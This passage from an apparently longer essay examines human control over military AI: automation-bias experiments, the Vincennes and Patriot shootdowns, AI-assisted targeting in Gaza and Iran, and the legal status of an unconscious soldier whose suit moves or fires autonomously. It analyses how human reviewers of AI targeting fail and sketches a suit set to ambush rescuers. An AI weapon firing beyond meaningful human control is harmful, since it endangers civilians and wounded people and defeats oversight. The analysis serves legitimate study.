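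Either the AI or the soldier could block a shot, so holding fire does not require deciding which of them understands the situation better. The AI may block a shot because it has a record that the building is a hospital, and the soldier may block one because she sees a child at the window.

For the unconscious soldier 300 metres from cover, the central AI may have the best information about which routes enemy guns can reach, but her comrades can better judge her condition. If none of them can see her, her suit's software may have the best information about her condition, but that may not be good enough to justify moving her.

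The harder cases combine both kinds of question. A squad clearing a town needs to know what is behind the next three houses and who is in the doorway ahead. The existing trials cannot show whether an AI or a sergeant would lead it better, because *Legal Is Not Good* and the nuclear war games test judgement without using sensors, and the flights that do use sensors involve almost no people to judge. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) offers a benchmark for legal risk, moral harm and regional bias in language models' military decisions, which could screen out bad systems cheaply before field trials.

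To test this decisively, organisers would put experienced squads in a mock town with training ammunition and randomly assign each squad to take orders from a sergeant, a sergeant with AI advice, or an AI. Actors would play fighters, residents and people trying to surrender, including some who do so clumsily. A separate team would jam the radios, plant decoys and break cameras without warning. Judges who did not know which squads were under AI orders would count wrongful shots, casualties and completed missions.

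Such a test would have to be large, because the worst errors should be rare. If a system makes wrongful shots in a share *p* of encounters, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*n* ≈ 3 / *p*.

To be 95% confident that the rate of wrongful shots was below one in 1,000, the organisers would need about 3,000 encounters without one. The sergeants would have to face the same encounters, since a rate of one in 1,000 could be much better or much worse than theirs.

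## Whether a human in the loop exercises real control

Soldiers can correct a central AI's mistakes about people only if they can overrule it. An officer at a screen who has to approve every shot from the unconscious soldier's suit controls the gun only if something he sees or thinks could stop it from firing.

The human in the loop needs enough time to look at the image and decide. He needs information besides the software's conclusion so that he can check a label such as "armed". He has to understand the software well enough to know where it tends to go wrong, for instance by mistaking long-handled tools for weapons. The army must also give him the authority to refuse and not punish him for using it. He will learn to approve if his superiors question every refusal and no approvals.

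Meeting one condition more fully does not make up for failing to meet another. For example, an officer with an hour to decide still cannot recognise a farmer if he has only the label.

### Why people accept a machine's mistakes

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) describe two kinds of error that automation bias can lead to, errors of commission and errors of omission. The officer makes an error of commission if he approves a shot at a farmer because the software labelled the man a fighter. He makes an error of omission if he overlooks a real attacker because the software raised no alarm.

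Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If software is right 999 times out of 1,000, a person who checks everything will nearly always find no mistake, and he is likely to stop looking closely. The total number of mistakes may still fall, but he will be less useful when the software fails.

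People are also bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half-hour. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge added that people who only monitor a machine lose the skill they need to take over from it. Designers automate the routine cases and leave the difficult ones to operators, who no longer get the daily practice that would have prepared them.

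The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite having evidence that it is more reliable than their own judgement.

### Experiments with military decisions

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person saw ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to identify each one as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

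People changed 23% of the answers they could change. When the adviser was an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing an answer, compared with 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The differences are modest, and changing an answer was not always a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right.

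In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the AI's advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong advice 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9%. These percentages appear to include rounds where the AI was right. In rounds where it was wrong, the cadets followed its advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%, based on a statistical model.

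This is encouraging evidence that a military population can resist automation bias, but it does not show that training made the difference. The civilians had taken the test three years earlier. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice answers right compared with the civilians' 52%, although the model adjusts for this. The survey took the cadets about 12 minutes, so it could not measure how attention changes over a long shift. It also did not test errors of omission.

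Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45% of rounds, which they interpret as algorithm aversion. That figure is doubtful. They say they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but they report 1,592 such rounds for the civilians. With five easier rounds each and an AI adviser in four of the nine conditions, one would expect about

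702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560

rounds with an AI adviser in total, whether or not it disagreed. The 45% therefore probably includes many people who were right from the start and had no reason to change their answer.

People deferred to the machine much more often in a simulated drone campaign described in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In the first of two experiments, 135 participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then returned without its symbol. Participants had to say which symbol it had carried, listen to a robot's opinion, answer again and decide whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed at random half the time. When it did, participants reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases, although the robot had told them it could be wrong. Their first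 answers were right 72.1% of the time, but their accuracy fell to 53.8%, close to chance, when the robot disagreed.

The results probably differed partly because people in the aircraft test could compare the advice with the picture in front of them. In the drone simulation, the evidence had disappeared and participants were on average only 55% confident in their first answers, so deferring to a robot that seemed intelligent was not absurd. The two experiments differed in other ways too, but together they suggest that a reviewer needs evidence to inspect more than a warning that the software is fallible.

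Advice can also change people's moral judgements. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US military cadets work for three months with an adviser in command exercises. The adviser was a robot for 41 cadets and a human for 21. In an imaginary war, the cadets then had to choose among five options, from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. After the adviser recommended sacrificing the civilians to minimise total deaths, 30 cadets changed their answers. Of those 30, 28 changed again when the adviser then recommended protecting the civilians.

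The robot influenced 20 of the 41 cadets it advised, and the human influenced 10 of 21, so they were about equally persuasive. The experiment had no group that reconsidered the question without advice, so it can't rule out that some cadets would have changed their minds anyway. Still, the advice contained no new facts about the war. Reserving a moral decision for a human does not ensure that the human makes it independently of the machine.

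### The Vincennes and the Patriots

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. As ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014) recounts, the crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter preparing to attack. The airliner was transmitting the correct civilian code but did not answer the ship's radio challenges. The Vincennes fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on board.

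The ship's Aegis combat system had accurate data on the aircraft. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, the airliner was climbing in a civilian air corridor, but the crew misread the data and concluded that it was descending at the speed of a fighter. The official investigation suggested that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role.

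The captain, Will Rogers, had very little time, because the flight lasted only about seven minutes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, he received the false report that the aircraft was descending 20 to 30 seconds before he fired, when he already had his superior's permission. He could have changed the outcome, but he had almost no chance to find out that the report was wrong.

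Kahn and colleagues present the case as algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. The 1988 accounts support the weaker claim that the system's altitude and speed data were right. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the aircraft would have remained "unidentified, assumed hostile" even if nobody had reported a military signal. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe had at first described the airliner as diving and outside its normal corridor, whereas the investigation found it climbing and inside the corridor.

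Rogers also had reason to fear the consequences of holding fire. The year before, an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark, killing 37 sailors, and the Navy had reprimanded her captain for failing to defend the ship. By contrast, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) records that the Pentagon ordered an administrative censure withdrawn after the Vincennes investigation. An officer comparing the two cases could conclude that holding fire was worse for his career than shooting.

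American Patriot air-defence crews made the opposite mistake during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when they shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. According to a 2004 accident summary by Britain's Ministry of Defence, the Tornado appeared on the crew's screen as a missile flying towards them and did not respond to an electronic request to identify itself. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence. They had trained to react quickly and trust the system. The ministry thought that if they had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

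Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures in the two incidents. They rely partly on *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems. The automated tracking and identification failed, and the units' established practice was to default to the automatic settings. Enemark, in *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, also thinks excessive trust was probably the cause.

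The Vincennes crew trusted the machine's data too little and the Patriot crews trusted the machine too much, so telling operators to trust machines more, or to trust them less, would have prevented only some of these deaths. Operators need a way to check whether the machine is right in each case, such as a second radar or a call to air traffic control, and enough time to use it.

### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

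In air defence, the speed of the approaching target limits how long operators have to decide. Software that recommends targets can put reviewers under similar time pressure by giving them a great many to check.

Kahn and colleagues report that Israel has used two such systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, to generate targeting recommendations and search databases of suspected combatants. How carefully people checked the results is disputed. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* reported that six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers alleged that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that early in the war officers often spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to confirm that the target was male. According to the magazine, the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

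The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine every target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* report, think the claim that reviewers had only seconds was probably wrong. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders accepted. The army's records could show how long the reviews took, but outsiders cannot check them.

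If Kahn and colleagues are right, people made the most important decision when they chose how certain the software had to be before it added someone to the list. A low threshold would put more civilians on the list, and even a patient reviewer could remove them only if he had evidence the software lacked. The evidence available to reviewers therefore matters, as well as the disputed number of seconds they took.

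Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, twenty people using Maven, the American system, in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 had in the 2003 Iraq war. They cite a March 2026 Bloomberg report that US Central Command used Maven extensively in the war against Iran, giving senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. They call such software a key part of how the United States attacked thousands of Iranian targets in a short period.

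These accounts describe how fast information reached commanders. They do not establish how long anyone spent on a particular target, how often reviewers rejected one, or whether the software caused any wrongful strike. Maven may have given reviewers more time by removing clerical work, depending on how many targets each person had to check.

### How many seconds each decision gets

If software produces *T* targets an hour and *r* reviewers share them equally, the average time available for each target, in seconds, is

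*t* = 3,600*r* / *T*.

Suppose that four reviewers receive 40 targets an hour. These numbers are invented. Each target gets

3,600 × 4 / 40 = 360 seconds,

or six minutes. If new software raises the number of targets to 800 an hour and the army keeps the same four reviewers, each target gets

3,600 × 4 / 800 = 18 seconds.

To restore the six minutes, the army would need

360 × 800 / 3,600 = 80 reviewers.

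The real time would be shorter, because people take breaks and have to open files. If the army wanted two of the four reviewers to check each target separately, each check would get nine seconds. Reviewers could spend less time on an obvious tank and more on a doubtful house, but only if they could tell within seconds which cases were doubtful.

An army that saves staff by automating the search for targets may need many of those people to check the results. If it won't pay for them, it can limit the number of targets instead. An inspector could calculate the average time available to check each target from staff rosters and target lists, without knowing how the software works.

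### What could make the check work

The most direct remedy is to give people more time to decide. In the Tornado case, a short wait would probably have saved the aircraft. Waiting is dangerous when a real missile is approaching, but a target from a database, such as a building or a name, rarely requires a decision within seconds. But more time is not enough by itself, since Holbrook's participants could look at the final image for as long as they liked and still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed.

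The limits on targets, place and time that the ICRC wants would also make supervision easier, since Mackworth's results suggest that people keep watch better over short periods than long ones. The evidence that these limits would help comes more from laboratories and common sense than from combat. They also depend on civilians staying out of the area, and Flight 655, a civilian airliner, flew into a battle that was already under way.

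Van Diggelen and colleagues propose that people make all the moral decisions while machines do tasks such as steering. But they point out that a task that looks technical, such as sorting radar contacts into friendly and hostile, may lead someone further down the chain to use force. They also cite an analysis that identifies 24 stages from the political decision to go to war to the final attack, so no single person makes "the" moral decision. They applied their methods to a search and rescue task with military users, but this was a design exercise that did not measure whether people controlled the machines better.

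Setting orders in advance would let people decide before they are under pressure. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that the concept of meaningful human control assumes too much step-by-step supervision. They prefer to adapt mission command, in which a commander sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to carry out the task. They support the idea with a fictional scenario and concede that machines meet several principles of mission command only in some contexts.

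Mission command works among people partly because a lieutenant can recognise when an order no longer makes sense. Software can probably follow a precise limit, such as never firing within 200 metres of a listed hospital, more reliably than a tired lieutenant. It is less likely to interpret an instruction to avoid needless deaths as the commander meant it. Orders set in advance therefore work well for prohibitions but are a poor substitute for judging a particular person on the spot. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible beforehand while letting people change the plan at the last minute.

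Wood (2026) suggests in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that soldiers should treat opaque AI as a handler treats a dog. A handler spends months learning what a particular animal does well and what frightens it, and is responsible for what it does. Wood distinguishes trust in a system's performance from moral trust. A drone that reliably finds and hits vehicles may deserve trust in its performance, but its handler cannot infer from this whether it takes account of civilians nearby.

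Feldman and colleagues likewise want specialist operators who watch combat AI for unusual behaviour, as mahouts watched their war elephants. In 1023, saboteurs drugged the drinking water of an Afghan ruler's elephants, and the animals rampaged through his camp. He ordered his men to kill the elephants, but the mahouts regained enough control to lead them into the forest to recover.

The analogy makes a good case for long training with one system, but it is not evidence that handlers could control AI. An animal often shows fear before it bolts, whereas software can fail without warning, and an update can change its behaviour overnight. The West Point results offer some indirect support. The cadets followed less of the bad advice than the young civilians did. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians hardly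 distinguished between the two. A handler needs to make that kind of distinction, but nobody has shown that people can still do so in combat.

The most ambitious remedy is to enhance the supervisor's brain. The US Air Force has considered having one pilot manage up to five armed drones, which could easily overload her with information. Enemark examines whether a brain-computer interface could help her intervene in time. He accepts that faster intervention might prevent wrongful deaths, but he rejects the idea because the interface would undermine the protection she is due if captured and diminish her moral agency while she fights.

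Military planners expect such interfaces to take decades, so there is no evidence that they would improve control. They would also pass the supervisor's judgement through another machine. If the army wanted her as an independent check on the software, it would have to be sure that the interface did not make her more likely to agree with the software.

### When a human check is a safeguard

An army can test whether its reviewers exercise control by giving them recommendations it knows to be wrong. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. Reviewers exercise real control if they stop most of the planted errors, but not if they approve nearly all of them. A low refusal rate in normal work doesn't show whether they exercise control, because the software may simply make few mistakes. The army would also have to record what happened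 to the careers of reviewers who refused recommendations.

A human check is most likely to work on a strike planned hours ahead, if the reviewer has his own evidence and can cancel the strike without justifying himself to an impatient superior. It is least likely to work on a stream of targets when the reviewer has 18 seconds for each. A ship's crew under missile attack cannot usefully approve each shot either, but they can still exercise real control if they take care over when to switch the gun on, how to keep it away from civilian traffic and when to turn it off as the attack ends.

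The officer supervising an unconscious soldier's suit might have real control over some of its actions but not others. If he has to decide whether the suit should walk her to cover, he may have a minute to look at her headset feed, call her comrades and ask a medic about her injuries. If he has to approve shots at people who appear for four seconds each, he can do little except agree. In the second case, the army should treat the suit as an autonomous weapon system and decide on that basis whether to allow it. Requiring the officer's approval would make the suit look safer than it is, and might persuade commanders to use it where they would never have allowed a gun that fired by itself.

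## Whether an unconscious soldier moved by a machine may be attacked

An officer who treats the suit as an autonomous weapon is deciding how his own army should regard it. But opposing soldiers who see the wearer fall in a blast, then get up or open fire, have seconds to decide whether they may shoot at her.

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on anyone whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as *hors de combat*. The ICRC lists three such groups: people in the power of an adverse party, people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and people who cannot defend themselves because they are unconscious or otherwise incapacitated by wounds or sickness. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. Rule 47 in the ICRC's study of customary law is almost identical and covers civil wars as well as wars between states.

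The rule matters most before anyone reaches the casualty. Case Matrix Network quotes a commentary by the lawyer Michael Cottier, who explains that the rule covers the time between a soldier dropping out of the fight and gaining a more secure status, such as prisoner of war. The soldier lying 300 metres from cover is in that period.

### How attackers judge who is out of the fight

In the Lieber Institute's *Down Is Not Always Out* (2021), Major Matt Montazzoli, a US Army lawyer, sets out the test the United States applies for whether a wounded enemy is protected from attack. The enemy must be wounded, the wound must make him incapable of defending himself, and he must neither commit a hostile act nor try to escape. Many wounded soldiers fail this test because they can still fight. The attacker must judge as a reasonable person would with the information available at that moment.

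According to Montazzoli, lying still does not by itself show that a soldier is out of the fight, because soldiers sometimes play dead. A pool of blood so large that the wound is obviously mortal would show it. But soldiers may not routinely shoot every fallen enemy to make sure, a practice known as a "death check". To shoot a fallen enemy, they need a good-faith belief that he or she is still in the fight.

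People apply the test inconsistently. In the Lieber Institute's *Hors De Combat* (2024), Major Adam Reitz, who teaches military lawyers, describes a case he gives his students. A bullet hits an infantryman in the thigh. He drops his weapon, reaches for his first-aid kit and screams for a medic. Most students say that the enemy may still shoot him, usually because his weapon is close by. When Reitz changes the wounded man to an American, most of them say he is out of the fight.

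Reitz partly blames the Pentagon's law of war manual, which protects only people "wholly disabled from fighting". A soldier who could still throw a punch might not meet that standard. Reitz would replace it with the wording of Article 41, which the US Joint Chiefs of Staff found acceptable although the United States never ratified the Protocol. He also suggests signs that a wounded enemy may still be fighting, such as a weapon in his hand, hands the attacker cannot see, or attempts to direct other soldiers' movements.

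The two lawyers disagree about doubtful cases. Montazzoli holds that an enemy soldier remains a lawful target until the attacker is reasonably certain the soldier is out of the fight. Reitz would presume that a clearly wounded soldier is protected, much as an attacker must presume, when in doubt, that a person is a civilian.

This disagreement matters for the unconscious soldier because the enemy may not be able to tell that she is unconscious. A blast can knock someone out without much visible bleeding, and if she falls on her rifle, the enemy can see neither her hands nor the weapon. The Pentagon's manual advises wounded soldiers to make their condition clear if possible, but she cannot do that. In Montazzoli's view, an enemy who honestly and reasonably doubts that she is incapacitated may shoot her even if her suit does nothing.

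### If the suit lies still

The law is settled if the suit lies still. The soldier inside is unconscious, cannot defend herself and is doing nothing hostile, so nobody who recognises her condition may attack her. The suit only makes her condition harder to recognise.

Her headset complicates matters because it may still be sending video to the central AI. In *Cyborg Soldiers*, Lubell and Al-Khateeb (2022) discuss a similar case, a wounded soldier whose brain implant keeps transmitting what she sees and hears. They ask how an enemy who has captured her should respond, and think the warring parties may need a process for assuring each other that such devices are off.

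Someone who directs other soldiers' fire is still taking part in the fighting, but the unconscious soldier is not directing anyone. Her camera is more like a radio still on in a wrecked tank. The enemy may destroy the radio, but the unconscious crewman beside it remains protected. By analogy, the enemy may lawfully target the headset but not its wearer. A rifleman 300 metres away could not reliably hit the headset without hitting her, so jamming the signal would be the better response.

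### If the suit walks her to cover

Once the suit stands up and walks, the enemy would have only a weak argument that she is attempting to escape, because an attempt requires a purpose and an unconscious person has none. The closest ordinary case is a casualty on a stretcher. Two soldiers who carry her away take her out of the enemy's reach, but nobody would call this an escape attempt on her part. The bearers are generally lawful targets if they are ordinary soldiers rather than medics, but the casualty is still protected.

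Soldiers do not lose their protection by expecting their comrades to carry them back if they are wounded. This weakens any argument by the enemy that she attempted to escape in advance when she switched on the automatic-return setting that morning. The condition about escape also makes most sense for people the enemy already holds, and this soldier has no captor to escape from.

A suit that could only rescue its wearer might itself be protected under the Protocol as a medical transport. The Protocol defines this as a means of transport assigned exclusively to medical transportation and controlled by a competent authority. The assignment may be temporary, as long as the transport has only medical uses throughout that period. The drafters had vehicles such as ambulances in mind in 1977, but a suit carrying a casualty to safety does the same job. A suit that was armed or collected targeting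 data on the way would not qualify.

Even if these arguments are correct, she would have much less protection in practice, because Article 41 protects only people whom the attacker should recognise as incapacitated. Soldiers may shoot at a retreating enemy, and she would look like one. Someone who had watched her fall and then saw her head lolling and her arms swinging might be expected to understand what was happening. But someone who first noticed her a minute later, through smoke, could lawfully shoot her, although she had done nothing to lose her protection.

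Wood, who expects an infantryman to look harder for wounded enemies than a pilot, has also argued for wider protection. In a 2021 article on autonomous weapons and *hors de combat* status, he and the philosopher Steven Umbrello hold that soldiers facing a sufficiently superior machine may already be "in the power" of the enemy, even if nobody has captured them. They argue that the machine should not attack these soldiers if they cannot defend themselves against it. They conclude that each type of autonomous weapon may need its own standard for who is out of the fight.

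Their argument would help the unconscious soldier if an enemy drone were circling above her. The drone could come closer and watch her for another minute without risking anyone's life, so its operator should have to look more carefully than a rifleman under fire. The argument would not help her merely because her own suit controls her body. The law protects people in the power of an adverse party, and the suit belongs to her own army.

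The argument could also restrict what her suit may do. If the suit was armoured and the enemy infantrymen had only rifles that could not damage it, they might be in its power and therefore protected. This reading of the law is contested. Soldiers have long attacked enemies who had no effective weapon against them, such as infantry facing tanks. On the traditional view, an enemy soldier remains a target until he surrenders or becomes incapacitated.

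### If the suit fires

No court appears to have decided whether a shot from a machine attached to an unconscious person counts as her hostile act. Arguably it does not, because Article 41 requires the person to abstain from hostile acts and she has done nothing. The opposing argument relies on the rule's purpose. Lubell and Al-Khateeb explain that the law protects incapacitated soldiers partly because they no longer pose a threat, so attacking them serves no military need. A soldier whose suit is firing at people does pose a threat, even if she did not decide to fire.

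The suit is easier to classify. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A suit that is firing a gun at the enemy clearly meets this definition, so the enemy may attack it, but the person inside makes the case difficult.

Montazzoli describes a comparable situation in which soldiers attacking a bunker see one of the defenders fall and are convinced he is out of the fight, while the others keep shooting. In the US view, the attackers may still use grenades, a recoilless rifle or air support against the bunker, even if they expect to kill the wounded man. They may not aim at him, and they must take feasible precautions to spare him, but they do not have to weigh his death against the military advantage. Other countries disagree. Australia, for example, requires its forces to count soldiers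 who are out of combat as they count civilians when judging proportionality.

If the suit is like the bunker, US forces could destroy it without weighing the wearer's life against the military advantage. Australian forces would have to weigh her life but would probably reach the same decision, because one expected death is unlikely to be excessive if the gun is about to kill several people. Both would have to consider safer options first, such as moving out of the gun's range or disabling its sensors.

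The two readings of "hostile act" lead to different results when the attacker can choose where to aim. Suppose a sniper has a clear shot at both the gun on the suit's shoulder and the wearer's head, and knows that she is unconscious. He may aim at her only if the suit's shots count as her hostile acts; otherwise, he must aim at the gun. But killing her would not stop the gun, because the software can keep firing it after she dies. So even a lawyer who thinks she has lost her protection would struggle to explain the military purpose of shooting her.

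The comparison with a bunker works less well if the suit uses her own arms to fire her rifle. The weapon is then in her hands, and the bullets that disable it will probably hit her. The comparison fails completely if electrodes make her muscles pull the trigger, because her body is then part of the mechanism the enemy needs to stop. In most real encounters, the sniper would not know that she was unconscious. He would see a soldier shooting at him, and nobody could expect him to recognise that she was out of the fight.

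By arming the suit, her own army would therefore remove most of the protection her injury gave her. If the gun had not fired, an enemy who recognised her condition would have had to spare her.

### The dispute over implanted weapons

Lawyers have debated a related problem for soldiers with brain implants. In a 2019 article, Amanda McAllister considered a "telepath pilot" who could fly an armed drone with her thoughts. According to *A Cyborg Soldier Is a Soldier Like Any Other* (Delbrassine, 2021), McAllister concluded that existing law could not protect such a soldier and that states needed a new Geneva Convention.

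McAllister argues in part that lawyers have not agreed whether an enhanced soldier is a person or a weapon, and that only a person can be *hors de combat*. But she thinks the problem would remain even if everyone agreed that the pilot was a person. An ordinary prisoner who wants to fight again has to reach for a gun, and his captors can see him do it, but the pilot could direct a drone strike while sitting quietly with her hands up. McAllister therefore doubts that the pilot could surrender believably unless the implant had an off switch that her captors could see and check.

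Delbrassine replies that an off switch isn't necessary. The implant has to command the drone by radio, so jamming the signal turns the pilot back into an ordinary soldier. Her captors could make her wear a helmet that blocked the signal, or jam it from a distance to avoid approaching her while the drone could still strike. The existing rule would apply for as long as the jamming lasted.

Delbrassine accepts that this works only if the enemy can identify telepath pilots. An army could give them a visible mark, but it might prefer to hide them. He suggests that the enemy could detect their transmissions or equip all its own soldiers with automatic jammers, and admits that these ideas depend on how the technology develops.

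His reply is convincing for a conscious prisoner with an implant that depends on radio. Jamming that does more than block a signal needs more care. Lubell and Al-Khateeb warn that an electromagnetic pulse or malicious code might disable hundreds of implants at once and injure the brains they are attached to. Some of these implants could belong to medics or wounded soldiers, whom the enemy may not attack.

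McAllister's concern is weaker for an unconscious pilot, because a pilot who has no thoughts cannot order a drone to attack, even if her implant keeps transmitting data. The armed suit creates the opposite problem, because it is designed to act when its wearer cannot.

Delbrassine's solution also does not work for a suit that can fight without a link. If the software and the gun are both on the suit, jamming cuts it off from the central AI but leaves it able to shoot. If the designers programmed the suit to fight by itself whenever it lost contact, an enemy who jammed it to disarm it would instead switch on its most dangerous setting. The solution would work only if the suit disarmed itself when it lost its link.

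One advantage of the suit over an implant is that the enemy can see it. They may not know whether it is armed or active, but they know to be careful, and captors can take it off. A suit with a large external switch that cut the power to its weapon would meet McAllister's demand for a visible mechanism. The enemy would still have to reach the switch and might have to cross the weapon's line of fire.

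### Soldier, weapon or means of warfare

Whether the law classes the soldier as a person or as part of a weapon affects both her protection from attack and the legal review of weapons. Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The United States is not bound by Article 36 but reviews weapons as a matter of policy.

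Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner (2016), in *Soldier 2.0*, define a weapon as something used in combat that can injure or kill people or damage objects. "Means of warfare" is a broader term that also includes weapon systems, platforms and equipment used directly to deliver force. Methods of warfare are the ways armed forces use these things. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner conclude that an enhanced soldier is not a weapon, because she is not herself the capability that someone applies to a target, but that her equipment may be one. An artificial arm that fires ammunition is a weapon, and a brain interface that operates armed drones is a means of warfare. A drug that keeps a soldier awake is neither, because it does not harm the enemy.

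By these definitions, a suit that only walks its wearer to cover is not a weapon and probably does not need a review, but a suit with a gun does. The review would examine the armed suit's normal or expected use and would have to establish whether the gun could cause unnecessary suffering, whether the suit could limit its attacks to lawful targets, and whether its users could keep civilian harm proportionate. A suit designed to keep firing when its wearer passes out would have to meet these requirements in that setting too, because it is part of the expected use.

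Tests of the suit should include whether it can recognise enemies who are out of the fight. This becomes much harder if the enemy has armed suits too. The suits of two unconscious soldiers could then shoot at each other and kill both wearers, because the gunfire would lead each suit to classify the other's wearer as an active fighter.

Koecke (2025), in *Merging man and machine*, goes further than Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner. She agrees that a soldier who controls a gun through a brain implant is not a weapon, but she argues that he becomes part of a weapon system, and therefore a means of warfare, because the system cannot work without him. An enemy can fire a captured rifle, but capturing the implanted soldier would not let the enemy use the gun without that soldier's brain. In her view, he also remains a combatant, with a combatant's rights and duties.

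Koecke examines two versions of such a system, each controlling a machine gun on an unmanned vehicle. In the active version, the soldier watches the surroundings through a camera, decides that someone is a lawful target, and fires by imagining that he is pressing a button. In the reactive version, a computer shows him a rapid series of images. His brain responds to a target roughly 250 to 500 milliseconds after he sees it, before he is aware of recognising anything, and the system uses this response as the command to fire.

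She finds the active version lawful because the soldier can hesitate, look again and weigh the likely harm to civilians. She borrows an example from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, in which a goatherd near an army platoon fires his rifle at a wolf that is taking his goats. In the reactive version, the gun might kill the goatherd before the soldier understands what he is seeing.

A supporter of the reactive version could propose testing it in a simulator. The army would compare the soldier's unconscious responses with his considered judgements and approve the system if they nearly always matched. Koecke replies that this would not satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions, because the same soldier could decide consciously, which would be at least as safe for civilians. She also requires that someone be able to stop an attack once the system has selected a target. The soldier can understand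 how the reactive system works and choose when to use it, but he cannot veto a shot that his brain has triggered before he knows about it. She concludes that the reactive version is unlawful in all circumstances.

Koecke gives two answers to the objection that an army might need the extra speed. The first is that a ban would slow both sides equally, and the second is that an army cannot justify a faster weapon by pointing to a pace of combat that such weapons created. The first answer assumes that the enemy obeys the ban. A better answer is that the reactive version would add little speed. Koecke assumes that the brain recognises a target faster than any computer, but object-detection software can already process dozens of images a second, so an army that cared only about speed would leave out the soldier's brain.

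Koecke's reasoning does not fully apply to the unconscious soldier. Koecke thinks the implanted soldier is not a mere instrument because he remains conscious and can end the connection at any time, and neither is true of the unconscious soldier. But the suit's gun works without the unconscious soldier's brain, so by Koecke's own test she is not part of the weapon system either, and is closer to a passenger.

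This changes if electrodes use her muscles to aim and fire. The system would then need her body but not her judgement, and she would have no control over it. Of all these cases, this comes closest to turning a person into a weapon. Gielas warns that surgically implanted interfaces may lead armies to regard soldiers as components or biological "platforms", and an unconscious soldier could not object to that treatment. The safer legal conclusion is that the electrodes and the gun are the means of warfare, and she remains a person who is being misused. If she counted as an object, the enemy could treat her as a military objective, and Article 41, which protects only people, would no longer apply to her.

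Koecke's argument about precautions does apply here, with one change. The soldier cannot consciously decide whether to fire, so the feasible alternatives are that someone else decides or that no shot is fired. A reviewer who followed Koecke would have to ask whether an officer could watch the suit and stop it in time. If not, the armed setting would fail for the same reason as the reactive implant.

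### Perfidy and the danger to other wounded soldiers

Perfidy means inviting an enemy's trust in the protections of the law of war in order to betray that trust. The Protocol prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, and lists pretending to be incapacitated by wounds as an example. A soldier who plays dead and then shoots the enemy medic who kneels beside her commits perfidy, but one who plays dead only to survive does not.

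The unconscious soldier is not pretending, so she cannot commit perfidy herself. Her commander might, if he set the suit to lie still until enemy soldiers came to help her and then fire. He would be using her real injury to win their trust and betray it, which probably meets the definition, although the Protocol's example concerns a feigned injury. There would be no perfidy if the suit had kept firing ever since the blast, because it would have given nobody a reason to trust it.

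The difficult case is a suit that holds its fire for a technical reason. Its developers might have programmed it to save ammunition by waiting until a target is within 20 metres. An enemy medic who approached would die just as he would in an ambush, but nobody would have intended to deceive him. Perfidy requires an intent to betray, so a court might find that nobody had committed it.

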